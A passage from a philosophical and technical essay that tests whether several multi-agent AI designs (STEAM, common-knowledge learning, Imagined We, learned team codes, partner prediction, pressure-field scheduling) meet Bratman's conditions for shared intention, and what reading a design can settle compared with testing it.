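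Tambe's system, STEAM, ran teams of up to 16 simulated helicopter pilots. Before STEAM, Tambe had given the pilots a separate coordination plan for each situation, but they kept meeting situations that nobody had planned for. Once, a lone scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of its company waited indefinitely for its report.

STEAM replaced those plans with 283 general rules about teamwork. The rules apply to *team operators*, which are plans that belong to a whole team or subteam, such as flying a route home. To start one, the leader broadcasts it and waits for every member to confirm. Each pilot keeps its own copy of the *team state*, a record of what the team mutually believes. A pilot can end a team operator only by updating this record.

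Suppose the pilots are flying home and one of them sees enemy tanks on the route. STEAM then works as follows:

1. The pilot's private beliefs now match a condition under which the flight plan counts as unachievable.
2. The pilot's copy of the team state doesn't mention the tanks, so it considers sending a message.
3. It compares τ × C₁ with C₂, where τ is the probability that the others don't already know, C₁ is the cost of the team falling out of step, and C₂ is the cost of the message. The others can probably see the tanks too, so τ is low, but C₁ is high enough to make the message worthwhile.
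4. The pilot broadcasts that the flight plan is over and that the next task is to evade a tank. It adds the tank's position and direction, because the next task depends on them.
5. The pilots update their team states, drop the flight plan and evade the tanks together. The one that saw the tanks doesn't turn away on its own.

A goal can also become unachievable because somebody can't do their part. The designer specifies how the parts combine. For example, waiting for a scouting report makes sense only if there are scouts. If the orders don't include any scouts, the pilots infer that the plan has failed and start a *repair*, which is itself a team operator. They look for a subteam that can do the job and has no critical commitment elsewhere, and its leader announces the change to everyone. If there is no replacement, as when the only scout has crashed, the company gives up the mission together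 and flies home.

These rules supply most of what a joint persistent goal requires, and agreement on each step helps the pilots' sub-plans mesh. Team operators also function much like intentions, since they persist until a listed condition ends them, exclude alternatives while active and require further steps. But a pilot that disagrees with its leader conforms, so STEAM lacks a framework for bargaining, and providing one is among the roles Bratman gives to shared intention.

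The guarantee also depends on what the pilots perceive and how well they estimate. STEAM rates τ and the costs only as low, medium or high, and assumes that pilots in the same place see the same things. A pilot that overestimates what the others know may therefore fail to send a message they need. Tambe compared STEAM with a "cautious" team that always communicated and a "reckless" team that rarely did. The cautious team sent at least ten times as many messages as the STEAM team, and the reckless team got stuck on the way to battle. A pilot that gets no answer repeats its message, but Tambe left open how a team could reach mutual belief over an unreliable channel.

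An agent can't follow a rule about responding to a partner's failure if it doesn't notice the failure. Simulated soccer players often couldn't tell that a teammate had failed to complete a pass, so rules about monitoring and repair were of little use to them, and only 110 of the 283 rules carried over.

Anyone who reads STEAM's code can at least find the goal. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) trace agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions back to work by Bratman and colleagues. They share Ricci and colleagues' worry that designers who rely on machine learning increasingly treat such explicit structure as unnecessary. Some researchers have trained their agents but built one element of cooperation into the design.

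### Acting on what both agents can see

Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018) built common knowledge into their agents in *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*. If two agents can see each other and each knows how far the other can see, whatever lies within both fields of view is common knowledge between them. A third agent that can see them both, but that neither can see, doesn't share this common knowledge.

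The two agents run the same controller on the information they share. Each works out the same joint action and carries out its own half, so they don't need to exchange messages. If they share too little information, the controller can let each agent decide alone.

When observations are noisy, the agents may disagree about what they have in common, and their controllers may then give slightly different probabilities to the same action. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reduce mismatches by giving both agents the same random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one controller gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.5, and each agent goes left if the number is below its own probability. The agents act differently only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, so they match 90% of the time. If each drew its own number, they would match half the time.

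In a one-step game where some information was common and some private, these agents did better than agents that always decided alone and better than pairs that used only their common knowledge. On three StarCraft maps, they learned faster than the leading methods of the time and ended up performing about as well as the best of them. Win rates on these maps are weak evidence of coordination, since Ellis and colleagues later found that teams could win on most maps of this benchmark without observing the battle. The agents also nearly always chose joint actions when they had a lot of common knowledge, which is more informative than their win rates.

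This design gives the agents common knowledge under the run-based definition of knowledge, provided that the designers correctly specified in advance what each agent can see. But that common knowledge is about things like the positions of soldiers, whereas Bratman requires common knowledge of intentions. The design also makes the two agents' parts of each joint action fit together, but the agents don't have meshing sub-plans, because the controller chooses a new joint action at every step and neither agent has a longer plan to keep.

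### Inferring what "we" are doing

Zhao (2023), in *Imagined We*, began with evidence that a shared reward isn't enough for agents to settle on a common target. Three simulated predators split the reward for every catch equally. They caught less as the number of prey rose from one to two to four, because each predator tended to turn towards the closest prey. When hunting also carried a small penalty for each predator, groups that shared rewards evenly stopped catching anything.

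In Zhao's alternative, each predator imagines a single agent, "We", made up of the whole group. It picks a prey that "We" might be hunting, works out what every member should do to catch it, and does its own part. It then watches what the others do and updates its belief about the group's target:

P(target | joint action) ∝ P(joint action | target) × P(target).

Suppose a predator at first thinks that prey A and prey B are equally likely targets. If the group's latest moves are three times as likely in a hunt for A as in a hunt for B, the predator now gives A a probability of 75%. It then uses its new beliefs to pick a target again, and repeats the process. Since every predator does this, they can converge on one prey without exchanging messages.

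With this method, adding prey no longer significantly reduced the catch. The predators stayed in contact with their prey for longer than the reward-sharing predators did, though not for as long as people playing the same game. Zhao reports that the model resembled people in how consistently the group pursued one target. But by Zhao's measure, both people and the model spread their catches over more targets than the reward-sharing predators did. The measure therefore supports the claim that the model hunts as people do, but not that its predators were more committed to a single prey than the reward-sharing ones.

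The Imagined We comes closest to meeting Bratman's first condition, because each predator has a target for the group and plans for everyone to reach it. Each predator also responds to the others' moves, and there is a rough form of persistence interdependence. If the others turn towards B, the predator treats their moves as evidence that "We" are no longer hunting A. It also works out what "We" expect of each member, which resembles Gold and Sugden's team reasoning.

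But the model assumes that there is a "We". A predator can be unsure which prey the group is hunting, but it can't consider the possibility that there is no group. If a stranger were chasing A for its own reasons, the predator would take this as evidence that the two of them were hunting A together. An agent built this way therefore has a partner's attitude even when it has no partner. The model would suit Bratman's purposes better if agents could also consider the possibility that each hunter is acting alone.

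### Codes that researchers call "joint intentions"

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation via Unsupervised Learning of Joint Intentions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave each team a common code to act on. At every step, the agent that can see the most others becomes a commander, and those it can see become its team. One network selects one of 16 codes based on the commander's current observation. Each member then chooses its own action based on the code and its observations so far.

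Nobody decides in advance what the codes mean. Training links each code to a particular change in the commander's view by increasing the mutual information

I(z; o′ | o),

where z is the code, o is what the commander sees now and o′ is what it sees next. In a StarCraft battle with three marines on each side, one code came to accompany joint attacks and another joint movement.

The method did better than four earlier ones in all six main tasks. In one of these, pursuit, agents had to attack prey together and lost points for attacking alone. Agents trained by the earlier methods learned never to attack, while those with codes learned to attack together.

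To find out how much the agents depended on the codes, Liu and colleagues replaced them with empty ones after training and ran 100 games of each task:

| Task | Performance with empty codes, as a share of normal |
|---|---|
| StarCraft, six agents against eight enemies | 0% |
| StarCraft, a battle in a corridor | 0% |
| StarCraft, five agents against six enemies | 0% |
| Pursuit | 56% |

Liu and colleagues describe this as close to random play, which fits the StarCraft results better than the pursuit result. But the StarCraft score is the share of battles won, so a team can drop to zero by fighting only somewhat worse. The agents may also never have received an empty code in training, and that alone could have disrupted their play.

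The experiment shows that the trained policy needs its codes, but an agent can need something that isn't an intention, such as the hidden list of random choices that Pair D needed to win every round of the matching game.

The codes are better candidates than the list because they respond to the situation. As training went on, agents kept to the same code for longer, and the agents that weren't commanders came to favour the codes that the commanders chose. Liu and colleagues take these results as signs that the codes represent long-term goals. But the network that picks the code uses only the commander's current view, so an earlier choice can't directly constrain a later one, and a code may persist only because the situation hasn't changed.

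The codes supply a common signal that helps the members' actions mesh. Members can follow it without knowing anything about one another's aims, just as rowers can follow the cox's call for a faster stroke without knowing why. Giving a team the wrong code would be a more informative test than giving it an empty one. If the attack code made every member attack even when retreating was clearly better, it would be working as a command.

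### Predicting a stranger's aims

The method of Liu and colleagues coordinates agents that trained together. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, designed an agent that tries to work out what an unfamiliar partner is doing. They first trained ten partners for Overcooked and grouped them by how well they played with one another. For two training pairs, A and B, the similarity score is

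s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)].

Therefore, if the agents in two pairs score 200 with their own partners and 100 with each other's, the pairs have a similarity of 0.5. Ni and colleagues then trained a specialist to play with each group.

They also trained networks to predict a partner's subgoals, such as picking up an onion from the pile, from a list of 44. One network was trained on all the partners, and each of the others on a single group. During a game, the agent finds the group whose network's predictions best match the general network's, then switches to the specialist for that group.

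In six of seven fully observable kitchen layouts, this agent did as well as or better than a single agent trained with all ten partners. It did so in all seven layouts when the players could see only part of the kitchen. Performance dropped when Ni and colleagues removed the selection step, so choosing a specialist to suit the partner helped.

Predicting subgoals mattered less, since average performance was only slightly lower when the networks predicted the partner's six basic actions instead of its 44 subgoals. The agent may therefore need little more than a way to recognise a partner's style of play. The subgoal labels also came from the game rather than from anything inside the partner.

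The design supplies one side of mutual responsiveness, since the agent adjusts to its partner, but the test partners were ordinary trained agents with no such method for adjusting in return. Two agents of the new type might adapt to each other, or each might keep switching specialists in response to the other's switches. Even if they did adapt, each would only be predicting the other's behaviour, which isn't enough for interlocking intentions.

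### A shared schedule instead of mutual belief

All these designers tried to give agents some part of a shared intention. Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, argues that agents can coordinate without one. In Rodriguez's experiments, small language models fill in a schedule of meetings without exchanging messages. The schedule is divided into two-hour blocks, each with a "pressure" score that rises with empty slots, double bookings and uneven use of rooms. Agents propose changes to blocks with high scores. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the schedule and accepts it only if it lowers the pressure.

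Rodriguez contrasts this with Cohen and Levesque's requirement that partners hold mutual beliefs about each other's commitments, and writes that "the shared artifact is the mutual belief". The method solved 48.5% of 270 problems, while agents that discussed each change solved 11.1% and a system that always worked on the worst block solved 1.5%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mutual belief. The pressure method could test changes to several blocks at once, whereas the others dealt with one block at a time. The system that focused on the worst block made no changes in two-thirds of its runs, because it kept returning to a block it couldn't improve.

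Rodriguez also varied the number of agents on easy problems. One agent solved 83.3% of them, two solved 93.3% and four solved 83.3%, but the differences weren't significant. An agent working alone has nobody to share beliefs with, so its success can't come from a substitute for mutual belief. Cooperation is also largely unnecessary, because a change to one block never affects another block's pressure score, so agents working on different blocks have no plans that could clash.

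The schedule's contents could still be common knowledge if all the agents can see it and all know that they can. But in Rodriguez's formal model, each agent sees only the block it is working on. Even a fully visible schedule would show only which meetings have rooms, and an agent with no interest in finishing the job might leave the same entries as a committed one.

Bratman allows that other mechanisms could serve the same functions as his building blocks, so the absence of mutual belief doesn't rule out shared intention. The pressure method would still have to coordinate action and planning and frame bargaining. It coordinates action to some extent, since the software picks compatible changes. But it replaces bargaining with a score, and it doesn't coordinate planning, because Rodriguez deliberately prevents the agents from seeing enough to plan together.

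The method also cannot recognise that a problem is impossible. Work stops when nothing scores badly enough to need attention, or when time runs out. Failed runs used about 900,000 tokens on average, and successful ones about 318,000. STEAM's pilots, by contrast, can conclude that their mission has failed and return together.

The pressure method therefore seems closer to Butterfill and Sinigaglia's collective goals, which can depend on something like the scent marks that ants follow. Rodriguez cites ant colonies as an inspiration. The results support the idea that some joint tasks don't need shared intention, which is useful for engineering. However, they don't show that a schedule can replace shared intention when one agent's plans affect another's.

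### What reading a design adds

Inspecting an agent's design is especially useful for showing that the agent can't meet a condition. Liu and colleagues' diagram of the network shows that a commander has no access to its earlier choices when it chooses a code, so it can't stick to one for its own sake. Watching it play could not prove this, however many games were observed. The design of a predator with an Imagined We likewise shows that it has no way to represent the absence of a group.

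Where designers have written explicit rules, reading them can also replace a difficult experiment. In the test with the bell and the gate, for example, an inspector could look up whether a rule against pushing the cook applies only during joint tasks. None of these six designs has such a rule, or anything else that makes an agent prefer to work through its partner's own intention.

With learned parts, inspection shows which information can reach a decision but not what the network does with it. Researchers' names for these parts don't help, since training would produce the same network if Liu and colleagues had called their codes "signals". Each design therefore leaves something for a tester to check:

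| Design | What the design settles | What a test still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| STEAM | An agent that finds the goal impossible considers whether its partners need to know | It notices the problem and judges correctly what they know |
| Common-knowledge learning | Partners with the same information compute the same joint action | They really can see what the designers assumed |
| Imagined We | Partners' moves change an agent's view of the group's target | It can tell a partner from a stranger who is chasing the same prey |
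| Codes for teams | Every member of a team receives the same code | Members use the code sensibly when it doesn't suit the situation |
| Partner prediction | A partner's behaviour affects which specialist plays | Two such agents adapt to each other without endless switching |
| Pressure method | The software rejects changes that don't lower the pressure | Agents still coordinate when a change to one block harms another |

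These tests can be narrower than those for an agent whose workings nobody knows. A tester who has read STEAM's rules doesn't need to check in every kind of mission that pilots inform their partners, because the same rule covers all missions. The tester can concentrate on fog, broken radios and other conditions in which a pilot might misjudge what its partners know.
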